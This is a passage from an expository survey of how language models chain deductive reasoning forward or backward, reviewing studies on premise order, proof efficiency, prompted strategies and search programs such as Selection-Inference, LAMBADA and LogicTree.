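They measured order with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of rules in the list with the same pair in a forward proof. The value is 1 if all pairs are in the proof's order, −1 if all are reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The other two versions had values of 0.5 and −0.5. The table below shows the share of valid proofs for problems that required 12 rules. "Shuffled" is the average for the three orders with values between 1 and −1.

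| Distracting rules | Order | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| 0 | Shuffled | 80.8% | 66.5% |
| 0 | Reversed | 84.0% | 57.5% |
| 5 | Forward | 80.5% | 64.0% |
| 5 | Shuffled | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| 5 | Reversed | 72.5% | 32.5% |
| 10 | Forward | 57.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | Shuffled | 40.0% | 18.2% |
| 10 | Reversed | 46.5% | 15.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and Google's PaLM 2-L both did best when the rules were listed in forward order. GPT-4-turbo did better with a reversed list than a shuffled one, while PaLM 2-L did worst with the reversed list. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, could hardly solve the 12-rule problems in any order but forward. Without distracting rules, GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30.0% in forward order to at most 2.0% in the others, and Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 16.5% to at most 0.5%. The order made little difference to GPT-4-turbo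 when the proof needed only four rules, with scores of about 99% in every order.

The mistakes suggest a reason. The models tended to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule wasn't applicable yet, they often made up the missing fact and applied the rule anyway. PaLM 2-L invented a fact in 8.5% of its answers with the forward order and 30.0% with the reversed one. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models overlooked rules in certain parts of the prompt by moving all the relevant rules to the beginning, middle or end of the problem while keeping them in forward order. PaLM 2-L's accuracy stayed between 35.0% and 36.5%.

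They found a similar effect in 220 maths word problems from GSM8K whose sentences they rearranged without changing the answer. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a random rearrangement, because the researchers used a program that tried different orders until it found one that made a model fail.

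### What left-to-right reading would explain

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-turbo did relatively well on reversed lists because this order suits backward chaining. Counting the passes a simple solver would need helps show whether the results support this. Suppose the solver repeatedly reads a chain of 12 rules with one premise each from top to bottom, applying each rule as soon as it can. If it chains forward, it needs one pass through a forward list and 12 through a reversed one. Backward chaining swaps these counts. A random order takes 6.5 passes on average in either case.

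PaLM 2-L behaved much like the forward solver. Without distracting rules, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 74.5%, 65.5%, 59.5% and 57.5% as the order of the list changed from forward to reversed. None of the four models behaved like the backward solver, for which the forward list should be hardest.

GPT-4-turbo fits neither description. It may have used both directions, but a simpler explanation is that it only chained forward and did better on reversed lists than on shuffled ones because of where the rules were. In a reversed list, the next rule a forward solver needs is always just above the last one it used, whereas in a shuffled list it could be anywhere. Without distracting rules, the difference is only 3.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200 problems, but with five distracting rules it grows to about 15 points.

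In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the rules come first, followed by the facts and the query. A model that reads from left to right processes the rules before it knows where the search starts or ends, so it can't yet chain forward from the facts or backward from the goal. It could combine rules with each other as it reads, which might make any orderly list easier than a shuffled one. But "if A then B" and "if B then C" give "if A then C" in either order, so combining rules doesn't explain why all the models preferred the forward list. The habit of using rules in the order listed does explain it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this habit comes from the design of language models or from the text they learn from, in which arguments may usually run forward.

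Putting premises in forward order can help even when the language model doesn't do the reasoning. *Premises Reordering in Forward Chaining Improves LLM Symbolic Reasoning*, listed at ICLR 2026, describes a method that first rearranges the premises to match a forward proof. A language model then translates them into a symbolic language, and a separate logic solver derives the answer. The method outperformed comparable systems on three benchmarks. According to the paper, the new order makes both the translation and the solver's search easier. Some of the benefit may come from the reordering step itself, because finding an order that matches the proof is part of finding the proof.

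Premise order is therefore a weak test of whether a model chains forward or backward. These experiments show that models have difficulty gathering scattered rules in the right sequence, which both methods require.

### Unnecessary steps in newer models

Irrelevant conclusions in a model's text are better evidence of how it searches. In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal and colleagues counted them for four newer models. They generated 500 maths word problems that took 2 to 13 steps, then added irrelevant statements from which a model could derive further irrelevant results. For comparison, they made problems of the same length in which every statement was relevant.

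The strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 97.6% of the problems with the most irrelevant material and 98.6% of the comparison problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, solved 41.0% and 52.4%. Irrelevant statements therefore reduced accuracy more than added length alone did, though the difference was slight for DeepSeek-R1.

A model may reach the right answer through a longer proof than necessary. Opedal and colleagues define the *efficiency* of a proof as the size of the shortest proof divided by the size of the model's proof. The table gives the average efficiency for correctly solved problems. It counts only derived statements, because a model may repeat a given fact just to dismiss it. Some of the irrelevant statements shared words with the question. For instance, if the question was how many cats Ryan has, an irrelevant statement could be about cats or about someone like Ryan's student.

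| Model | Efficiency with no shared words | Efficiency with shared names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.1% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 67.8% |

The figures for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 come from a cruder analysis that matched only arithmetic expressions, so it is safer to compare the two columns than the rows. DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly every problem, but when the irrelevant statements resembled the question, roughly a third of its calculations were unnecessary.

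The drop from the first column to the second shows that the goal influenced the search. A solver that ignored the question would waste the same amount of work whether or not the irrelevant statements shared words with it. The models seem to have used shared words as a rough sign of relevance. This resembles a crude version of the distance estimate in A* search, and it fails when irrelevant statements contain words from the question. So these models were goal-directed by the definition used here, but not necessarily because they had worked out which statements the answer depends on.

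Even this simple cue sometimes had no visible effect. In one problem, the question was how many parrots Eddie has, and only the statements about parrots mattered. Llama-3.1-8B first calculated how many keys Rahel has, then Winnah's packets, then Imogene's crayons, before turning to the parrots. The problem introduces the items in the same order, so the model appears to have started at the beginning of the problem, much like the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

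Opedal and colleagues also gave the models the answer and asked for a proof, as in "Show that Yanick has 5 drones" instead of "How many drones does Yanick have?" On the problems without shared words, efficiency fell from 71.8% to 57.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57.3% to 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although a more specific goal should not make a backward search harder. The researchers attribute the drop to training data, in which maths word problems usually ask for a number. This suggests that the models relied more on familiar kinds of questions than on a general method of working back from a goal.

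The order of the written steps again looked depth-first. For the two smaller models, Opedal and colleagues counted how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn each model's sequence of conclusions into that of a depth-first or a breadth-first search. Both models' sequences were closer to depth-first. The prompt contained five worked examples, but the researchers had chosen ones in which both searches would derive the conclusions in the same order, so the examples can't explain why the models were closer to depth-first. The steps in the examples did run forward, however. Opedal and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

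Output length would be a poor substitute for these measurements, because both unnecessary steps and wordiness increase it. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found that larger models in one DeepSeek family solved harder problems but did not use fewer tokens to do so. This finding doesn't establish whether the larger models searched any better.

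### From choosing steps to carrying them out

The balance between choosing steps and carrying them out seems to have shifted since 2022. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models to write proofs in a small formal language that a program can check. The program tolerates minor deviations in notation and identifies the first real error, so the researchers could distinguish a bad plan from a mistake in carrying it out. Leading models often had a surprisingly good strategy but made mistakes in individual steps. Some models also used a faulty inference in their own proofs, then rejected the same inference when it was presented in isolation.

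This is nearly the reverse of what Saparov and He found, but the tasks differ. PrOntoQA requires only modus ponens, so there are few ways to get a single step wrong. The proofs in the newer study use a wider range of inference principles. Models that perform similarly on other tests also score differently on these proofs. On one set of proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%.

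Execution is also the main difficulty in PROLONG, the benchmark of Prolog problems that Al-Negheimish and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 100 programs at each of twelve depths from 0 to 22, and each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query, which makes 2,400 problems. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. All eight models came out between February and April 2026, so the results don't cover the newest models.

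GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% accuracy at depth 20. Even the models near chance weren't guessing at random. Several increasingly answered that the query was unprovable as the problems got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable. The Qwen3.5 models more often failed by reaching the limit of 82,000 tokens before they gave an answer.

Wrong turns can't explain these failures, because each statement in PROLONG has at most one rule that concludes it, and the proof uses all the rules. A typical program at depth 22, the greatest depth, has about 2,400 rules. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22, that is about eight tokens per rule, hardly enough to state each conclusion once. The models must have left most of the proof unwritten, whether because they did part of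 the work internally or because they gave up.

PROLONG also includes an example of a model that writes its reasoning backward without being told to. The model has to decide whether the query "can be proven given the background program". The prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, but no direction or worked examples. Al-Negheimish and colleagues print the full reasoning of another model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, on a problem of depth 4. The model starts with the query, finds the rule that concludes it, turns the rule's premises into subgoals and continues down to the facts. When it checks its work, it lists the subgoals from the query down to the last fact, then the conclusions from that fact back up to the query.

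This is only one trace, and the notation may have encouraged the backward order. Prolog rules put the conclusion before the premises, Prolog itself chains backward, and many explanations of Prolog programs in a model's training data probably do too. InstructGPT wrote forward proofs when its prompt contained eight forward proofs, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking wrote backward reasoning when its prompt contained a Prolog program, so both may have followed the conventions of their prompts.

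## What models do when told to use a strategy

A prompt can also tell a model which direction to reason in. McGinness and Baumgartner asked nine leading models to solve PrOntoQA problems by forward chaining, backward chaining or magic sets, a method that works backward to find the relevant rules and then forward using only those. The models came from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025, three from each date.

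### The problems and the prompts

The researchers generated 300 problems, 100 each with one, two and three hops. The problems contain distractors, and their rules can be false in the real world ("Snakes are cats"), so general knowledge is little help. In the printed example, Alex is a sheep and a vertebrate, and the solver must decide whether Alex is luminous. The proof goes from sheep to feline to snake to luminous. A forward solver that ignored the query could derive 14 conclusions from the 15 rules, but the proof needs only three of those conclusions. A backward solver would visit at most four subgoals, one of them a dead end about dogs, so backward chaining should save a lot of work on problems like this.

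Each model received the problems with six prompts. One contained only the problem, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third added a worked example, whose steps ran forward. The other three gave the steps of forward chaining (the bottom-up prompt), backward chaining (the top-down prompt) and magic sets.

These prompts came from an earlier study, *Steamroller Problems*. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) tried between two and ten versions of each prompt and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. They did not choose prompts by how closely models followed the strategy.

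The top-down prompt also contains a logical mistake. If the query is "Does Sam not swim?" and one of the rules is that birds swim, the prompt tells the model to ask "Is Sam not a bird?" But even if Sam isn't a bird, Sam might still swim. A sound backward solver would check whether Sam is a bird and, if so, conclude that Sam swims.

### Checking the order of the steps

To measure whether a model followed the strategy it was told to use, McGinness and Baumgartner listed the facts and rules that each proof requires in forward order. For Alex, the given statements are that Alex is a sheep, that sheep are felines, that felines are snakes, and that snakes are luminous. The top-down strategy requires the reverse order, and the magic-set strategy requires a reverse pass followed by a forward one.

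The check searches the model's response from start to finish for the items on the list, in order, and ignores everything else. The response is *faithful* if it contains them all in that order. For example, a response can pass the bottom-up check even if it also mentions that Alex is sunny. A response fails if it states the three rules before mentioning that Alex is a sheep, unless it repeats the rules afterwards. To recognise the statements in free text, the researchers wrote 118 search patterns and reviewed 835 responses by hand.

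Because the check ignores extra steps, it can't show whether the goal guided the search. A response that derived all 14 conclusions about Alex could pass the bottom-up check, as could one that derived only the necessary three. A response could also pass both the bottom-up and top-down checks by working backward and then summarising the proof forward. The check also covers only the order in which steps are written, not the order of the search.

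### Accuracy and faithfulness

For each strategy, the table shows the share of answers that were correct and the share of those correct answers that passed the order check. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

| Model | Bottom-up: correct | Bottom-up: faithful | Top-down: correct | Top-down: faithful | Magic sets: correct | Magic sets: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 69.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 70.6% |
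| Gemini Pro (2023) | 72.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 48.0% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95.0% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 45.7% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.3% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 97.3% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 79.3% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 98.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 68.0% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 96.7% | – | – |
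| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| o3 (2025) | 100% | 100% | – | – | – | – |

The models from 2023 and 2024 followed the bottom-up strategy more often than the top-down one. For the two weakest, the top-down prompt also led to worse answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro both scored 56%, which is within the range that random guessing on 300 true-or-false questions would nearly always produce (41.5% to 58.5%). By 2025 the difference between the two directions had almost disappeared, although o3 completed only 123 bottom-up problems and has no top-down result.

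Describing a procedure improved some models' accuracy. Claude 3 Opus scored 83% with only the problem, 85% with the worked example and 97.3% with the bottom-up prompt. The worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy to 94%, and the bottom-up prompt added little more. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 98.7% with only the problem, so it had almost no room to improve. It also scored at least 99.3% when the researchers replaced the benchmark's usual nouns and names with new ones, so it probably hadn't memorised the problems.

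Response length roughly indicates how much a model detours, which the order check ignores. Six of the eight models with results for both directions wrote less with the top-down prompt than with the bottom-up one. GPT-4o's average fell from 706 tokens to 437. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were longer with magic sets, a technique meant to reduce work, than with backward chaining (2,113 tokens compared with 1,019).

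The high faithfulness of the 2025 models is weak evidence about how they search. These models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI doesn't release o3's full reasoning, so the researchers could only check the answer o3 gave afterwards. o3 could have solved a problem in any order and then arranged the steps as the prompt required.

### GPT-4's correct answers in the wrong order

GPT-4 was most accurate with the top-down prompt, even though it often didn't write its steps in the prescribed order. It answered 296 of the 300 problems correctly, but only about 135 of these answers passed the check. Of the correct answers, 96% contained every step the proof required, but roughly 150 of these complete proofs were in some other order.

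Backward chaining in GPT-4's written reasoning therefore can't explain most of its success with this prompt. The prompt's repeated warnings about negation may have helped, because overlooking a "not" reverses the answer whichever way the model reasons. Some of the improvement over the bottom-up prompt could also be due to chance, since the difference is only 11 problems.

GPT-4 also seems to have been able to write out a backward pass. A faithful magic-set response has to begin with a complete one, and 96.3% of GPT-4's correct magic-set answers passed that check. Perhaps the magic-set prompt was better at eliciting a backward pass because it asked for a set of subgoals, or perhaps the scoring of the two strategies differed in practice.

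The instructions may also have lowered the top-down scores. In the top-down prompt, the model was told to list all the facts before reasoning, but the check requires the relevant fact at the end. A model that traced the query back to "Is Alex a sheep?" and didn't repeat the answer from its list could fail the check even though it had chained backward.

### How much depends on the scoring

The results for Claude 3 Opus show how sensitive the measure is to the order in which a response lists rules and facts. In an earlier paper, published in May 2025, McGinness and Baumgartner reported results for the six older models, and Claude was an exception because it rarely passed the bottom-up check. They found that its responses consistently gave the rules first, then the facts, then the conclusion. They counted this as unfaithful because bottom-up reasoning should start from the facts, but the bottom-up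 prompt had told the model to list the rules before the facts.

In the later paper, Claude's bottom-up faithfulness is 96.3%. Both papers report the same accuracy and average response length (455 tokens) for Claude, so the researchers appear to have rescored the same responses. The earlier paper extracted the statements with spaCy, an open-source language-processing program, and the later one used search patterns and human review. A human reviewer might, for instance, notice that Claude used a rule again after stating the fact.

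The researchers also changed which responses they counted. The earlier percentages are shares of the responses that contained all the required steps, while the later ones are shares of the correct answers. This difference can't explain much of the change for Claude, because nearly all its bottom-up responses were both correct and complete.

The ranking of the strategies also changed. In the earlier paper, the models followed magic sets less well than the other two strategies, which the researchers attributed to the procedure's complexity. In the later paper, all six of these models followed magic sets more often than the top-down strategy. The gap between bottom-up and top-down is large for most of these models, but its exact size may also depend on the scoring.

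### Following an instruction and choosing a direction

*Steamroller Problems* concludes that language models prefer bottom-up reasoning and are best at following it. The order check is relevant only to the second claim. In the later study, McGinness and Baumgartner report no faithfulness scores for the three prompts that didn't prescribe a strategy, so their results don't show which direction the models used on those prompts.

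All three papers cite Kazemi and colleagues, who briefly tested proofs written backward, for the claim that chain of thought is mainly forward. A model can follow forward instructions better than backward ones and still reason backward when it isn't told which direction to use, as Qwen3-30B-Thinking did with a Prolog program. The responses to the two simplest prompts could show whether models prefer a direction, since those prompts neither described nor demonstrated one.

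### Strategies from psychology

Psychologists have classified spontaneous reasoning differently. In 2002, Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst and colleagues asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems about coloured marbles in a box. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave the same 12 problems to five language models. They asked the models to think step by step but showed them no worked examples, to avoid suggesting a strategy.

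One problem has three premises. There is a blue marble if and only if there is a white one, there is either a white marble or a red one but not both, and there is a red marble if and only if there is a pink one. The question is whether it follows that if there is a blue marble, there is a pink one. Two of the strategies that people used are the following:

- In *supposition following*, the reasoner assumes something and traces its consequences. Suppose there is a blue marble. Then there is a white one, so there is no red one, so there is no pink one.
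- In *chain construction*, the reasoner links conditional statements, each starting where the previous one ended. A blue marble implies a white one, a white one rules out a red one, and without a red one there can't be a pink one, so a blue marble rules out a pink one.

Both show that the proposed conclusion doesn't follow. People also combined premises into a series of new compound statements, joined several premises into one long statement, or drew a diagram of the possibilities. Diagrams were the most common strategy among people, who had pen and paper, but none of the models drew any. The models sometimes used formal logical notation, which the people did not.

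Two annotators labelled the strategies in 300 responses, 60 from each model, and agreed almost perfectly. A response could contain more than one strategy. Zephyr-7B used supposition following in 60% of its responses and chain construction in 18%, while Llama 2 70B used supposition following in 45% and chain construction in 50%. Mistral-7B used supposition following and the compound strategy each in 35% of its responses.

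These preferences are more spontaneous than the behavior in experiments that prescribed a strategy, but the models were small or weak even by 2024 standards. They answered correctly 40% to 57% of the time, about as often as guessing would, and no model reasoned soundly in more than 32% of its responses. They sometimes inferred "if not A then not B" from "if A then B", the same kind of mistake as in the top-down prompt's example about Sam.

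### How these categories relate to direction

Supposition following runs forward because the reasoner treats an assumption as a temporary fact and derives what follows from it. But the goal can determine which assumption to make. To test whether a blue marble implies a pink one, it makes sense to assume a blue marble first, because that is the condition in the proposed conclusion. Mondorf and Plank found that models sometimes assumed a marble that the conclusion didn't mention and then derived useless results, so supposition following is not always guided by the goal.

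Chain construction doesn't imply a direction either. A reasoner could build the chain about marbles forward from "blue", or backward from "pink" by looking for statements that lead to it, and write down the same chain. The psychological categories describe the form of the intermediate statements, not which end the search starts from.

Some puzzles fit neither forward nor backward chaining. In TruthQuest puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who does which. In one puzzle, A says that if C is truthful, B is a liar. B says that A is truthful if and only if C is a liar, and C says that A is truthful. The solver has no given fact about anyone's honesty to chain forward from or proposed conclusion to chain backward from, but can instead suppose that C is lying. Then A must be a liar too. But A's statement only concerns the case in which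 C is truthful, so it counts as true in standard logic, which contradicts A being a liar. C is therefore truthful, so A is truthful and B is a liar.

### Can prompts steer these strategies?

In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) used TruthQuest to test whether models can adopt these strategies when asked. Their prompts defined a strategy and outlined its steps. They labelled 100 responses per prompt from Microsoft's Phi-4 and from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, here called R1-Distill. The table shows how often each strategy appeared when the prompt asked for it and when the prompt named no strategy.

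| Strategy | Phi-4: requested | Phi-4: no request | R1-Distill: requested | R1-Distill: no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99% | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| Chain construction | 61% | 12% | 53% | 11% |
| Compound statements | 81% | 12% | 78% | 34% |
| Joining premises | 55% | 17% | 32% | 2% |

Asking for a strategy made it more common in every case, although some strategies remained difficult to elicit. When no strategy was requested, both models used supposition following far more often than the others, as expected in puzzles that provide no facts to start from. Zhang and colleagues also used broader labels than Mondorf and Plank did in the earlier study. They counted a response as chain construction if each step led to the next until it reached a conclusion, whereas Mondorf and Plank required a chain of conditional statements.

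Changing the strategy hardly affected accuracy. Phi-4 solved 47.2% of the TruthQuest puzzles with no prescribed strategy and between 45.1% and 49.0% with one. For R1-Distill, the figures were 63.4% with no prescribed strategy and between 61.4% and 63.0% with one. The differences were equally small on ZebraLogic, a collection of puzzles about matching people, pets and other attributes to houses.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless see potential in choosing the right strategy for each problem. At least one of the four strategy prompts led Phi-4 to the correct answer on 82.9% of the TruthQuest puzzles. But the model had four attempts at each puzzle, and the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness. If the four attempts had succeeded independently at their observed rates, at least one would have been correct on about 92% of the puzzles. Because some puzzles are harder than others,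 repeated attempts with a single prompt would probably solve fewer than 92%, but they might still match the 82.9%.

The same problem affects the methods for combining the four answers. On TruthQuest, the best method for Phi-4 took a majority vote, broke ties with the model's own probabilities, and raised accuracy from 49.0% to 57.3%. The best method for R1-Distill used a model to check the reasoning and raised accuracy from 63.4% to 74.1%. On ZebraLogic, the gains were at most 2.4 percentage points. Voting among several answers to the same prompt can also improve accuracy, so the study would need to compare its methods with that kind of voting to show that the variety of strategies made the difference.

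## Programs that impose a direction on the model

A program can enforce a search strategy that a model might not follow if the prompt only described it. In the systems below, ordinary code runs the search and calls a language model only for single steps, such as drawing one conclusion from two sentences or finding the rules that apply to a subgoal. The sequence of calls shows which statements the search visited and in what order, so the direction of the overall search is visible even though the computation inside each call is hidden.

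Programs that impose a direction have led their designers to opposite conclusions about which direction suits language models better. The programs also differ in what they store, when they stop and whether they can recover from a wrong choice. These features affect the results too, so comparing the programs does not isolate the effect of direction.

### Selection-Inference

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step of forward chaining into two calls to a language model. In the selection call, the model receives the question and the whole theory and picks the statements to use next. In the inference call, it receives only those statements and writes a conclusion. The program adds the conclusion to the theory and repeats the two calls.

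In the Max problem, the model might first select "Max is a wumpus" and "wumpuses are vumpuses". The inference call would then contain only these two sentences and produce "Max is a vumpus". Because this call doesn't include the question, the model can't adjust the conclusion to fit an expected answer.

In the selection call, the model often made up facts when Creswell and colleagues let it write out its selection freely. They therefore had it score every statement in the theory, took the most probable one, and repeated the scoring to find the next statement to go with it.

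In a follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), Creswell and Shanahan call Selection-Inference "Valid Forward Reasoning". It is forward chaining, since each conclusion follows from statements already in the theory. But it is also goal-directed, because the question is in the model's input when it selects statements. Comparing Selection-Inference with a backward program therefore means comparing two goal-directed searches.

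Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten reasoning tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family. The method more than doubled the model's accuracy compared with answering directly, and often beat a Gopher model 40 times as large. The method also handles open questions, such as "What is Emily afraid of?", which give a backward solver no definite statement to start from.

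The program cannot detect when it has finished. It runs for a fixed number of steps and treats the last conclusion as the answer. With a limit of three steps in the Max problem, a single detour to "Max is a zumpus" would leave too few steps to reach "Max is dull".

### LAMBADA's four modules

LAMBADA, the program by Kazemi and colleagues, chains backward. It uses a language model for four tasks, each with its own prompt and worked examples:

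1. *Fact check* looks for a fact that proves or disproves the current goal. The model picks the most relevant fact and compares it with the goal. If that settles nothing, it tries one more fact.
2. *Rule selection* finds all the rules whose conclusion matches the goal, whether or not either contains a "not".
3. *Goal decomposition* turns the premises of one of these rules into subgoals.
4. *Sign agreement* compares the rule's conclusion with the goal. If both are positive or both are negative, proving the subgoals proves the goal. Otherwise it disproves the goal.

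The code runs these modules recursively. It checks the facts, selects the rules, tries the shortest rule first, and calls itself on each subgoal with the depth limit reduced by one. When the limit reaches zero, it can still check facts but can't apply more rules. If no rule works, it returns "Unknown".

Kazemi and colleagues describe a run on a ProofWriter problem in which the goal is "Dave is not green". The relevant facts are that Dave is white and that Dave is young. The search involves six rules:

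| Rule | Premises | Subject of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | green | nice |
| 3 | blue, cold | green |
| 4 | white, young | kind |
| 5 | cold | blue |
| 6 | nice, kind | green |
| 8 | kind, young | cold |

The search goes as follows:

1. No fact settles whether Dave is green. Rules 3 and 6 both have a conclusion about being green, and the program starts with rule 6 because it is shorter.
2. Rule 6 requires Dave to be nice, and rule 2 reduces "Dave is nice" to "Dave is green". This is the opposite of the original goal, so the search is going in a circle. But the program only recognises exact repeats, so it continues.
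3. For "Dave is green", rule 6 leads to "Dave is nice" again. This is an exact repeat, and the program abandons it. Rule 3 leads to "Dave is blue", and rule 5 reduces that to "Dave is cold". The search is now four levels below the goal and has reached the depth limit, so the whole branch fails.
4. Back at the original goal, the program tries rule 3. "Dave is blue" again leads to "Dave is cold", but this time there is enough depth left to apply rule 8, which requires Dave to be kind and young. Rule 4 proves "kind" from the two facts. This establishes "cold" and "blue", so both premises of rule 3 hold.
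5. Rule 3 concludes that Dave is green, and the goal says that Dave is not. The signs disagree, so the program reports that the goal is false.

"Dave is cold" fails in step 3 and succeeds in step 4, so the program has to store the remaining depth with each failure. A forward solver could have reached "Dave is green" from the two facts by applying rules 4, 8, 5 and 3, although it might have derived other conclusions about Dave on the way.

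### Results with PaLM

Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA in 2022 with PaLM 540B, a long-outdated Google model. On ProofWriter problems of up to five steps, with "Unknown" as a possible answer, LAMBADA's label accuracy was 44% higher than chain of thought's and 56% higher than Selection-Inference's. On five-hop PrOntoQA problems, it was 37% and 113% higher, respectively.

These gains are relative, so if LAMBADA's accuracy was 113% higher, Selection-Inference's can't have been above 47%, which is worse than guessing between two labels. The scoring contributed to this. When either program failed to find a proof on PrOntoQA, the researchers counted its answer as "disproved", but more of the goals in their sample were provable than disprovable, so a program that never found a proof would have scored below 50%.

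Chain of thought often reached the right label through faulty reasoning. Of 50 correct answers to five-step ProofWriter problems without the "Unknown" option, only 28% had a valid proof. In 48%, the model invented a fact or rule, usually as a shortcut to the answer. The model could also have exploited patterns in the data. For example, most goals containing "not" were false, and most others were true. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid, and its separate modules can't use such patterns because none of them receives both the whole problem and the final question of whether the goal is true.

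On problems of depth 1, LAMBADA needed 3.8 times fewer model calls than Selection-Inference, and at depth 5 it needed 11.8 times fewer. It still needed many more than chain of thought, which takes a single call. Its calls also have to run one after another, since each depends on the result of the last.

The program is only as reliable as its modules. When the modules were tested separately, rule selection was the least accurate, followed by goal decomposition. With a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, fact checking and rule selection became much worse, but the other two modules did not. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that comparing a goal with many statements at once requires a larger model than handling a single rule does.

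### Why Selection-Inference fell short

Kazemi and colleagues conclude from these results that backward chaining is the better choice. Both programs used the same language model, so differences in the model can't explain the gap. But the researchers' analysis of the failures suggests that much of the gap had little to do with direction.

One problem with Selection-Inference was that it repeated conclusions. In the ProofWriter problems where it missed an existing proof, only 29% of its runs produced five different conclusions, and 7% produced the same conclusion five times. Classical forward chaining can't repeat conclusions, so a check for duplicates would have brought Selection-Inference closer to the procedure it was supposed to represent.

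Selection-Inference also had little room for error. It had five inferences for proofs of up to five steps, so one wasted inference could make it fail. LAMBADA could use most of its calls on a dead end, as it did with Dave, and then try another rule. Selection-Inference also picks statements one at a time, so if the first is unsuitable, it can only look for the best match to that statement.

The researchers also found that later inferences in failed PrOntoQA runs were less likely to belong to the proof than earlier ones. They attribute this to the theory growing, which makes the right combination of statements harder to find. But the theory grows by only one statement per inference, and an early inference outside the proof would produce the same decline if the model then continued from its latest conclusion, as InstructGPT tended to do.

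They also argue that backward chaining has a more natural stopping point. Selection-Inference lacked one, but forward chaining can stop when no rule adds anything new, and on theories like these a classical program reaches that point in linear time. The comparison therefore shows that a backward program with backtracking, a cache and a sensible halting rule beats a forward program with none of these.

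### Writing the proof backward isn't enough

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether direction was the main advantage by rewriting the chain-of-thought examples in an ordinary prompt so that the proofs ran from the goal to the facts. The model still wrote its whole answer in a single pass, with no program controlling the search.

Label accuracy was similar in the two directions. Forward chains were more accurate than backward chains when "Unknown" was a possible answer and less accurate when it was not. But the backward chains contained far fewer valid proofs, so the researchers suspect that the model relied more on patterns in the data when it wrote backward. They say the result agrees with Gontier and colleagues' earlier study of models trained to write proofs.

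This test isolates the written order much better than the comparison with Selection-Inference, but it doesn't show that backward search is worse, because the examples demonstrated finished proofs instead of searches. A finished backward proof has no dead ends, so a model that imitates it has to pick the right rule every time. In the Max problem, a model that writes "Max is dull if Max is a lorpus" can't reach a known fact, and must either go back, which the examples never show, or make something up. A forward detour to "Max is a zumpus" is less harmful, because the statement is true and the model can still return to the useful statement. Models may also have seen more forward proofs than backward ones in training.

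### LogicTree, a forward program with a memory

He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, built a forward program that avoids most of the weaknesses of Selection-Inference. Each given fact becomes the root of a tree, and the program explores the trees one after another, depth-first. It has four language-model modules:

1. *Forward selection* takes one fact and finds the rules that have it as a premise.
2. *Derivation* applies one of these rules. If the rule has further premises, this step fails for the time being.
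3. *Backward selection* then looks for the missing premises among everything the program has established so far. If it finds them, the program repeats the derivation.
4. *Verification* checks whether the new conclusion proves or contradicts the goal.

In the earlier ProofWriter example, forward selection would start with "Charlie is big" and find the rule that anyone big and young is quiet. Derivation would fail until another branch had established that Charlie is young and added this fact to the store that all branches share. To prevent repetition, the program treats a branch as a dead end if its conclusion is already in the store.

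This procedure reduces the combinatorial problem that Kazemi and colleagues saw in forward chaining. The model goes through the rules for one fact, then checks whether the other premises are in the store, so it never has to pick two facts and a rule together.

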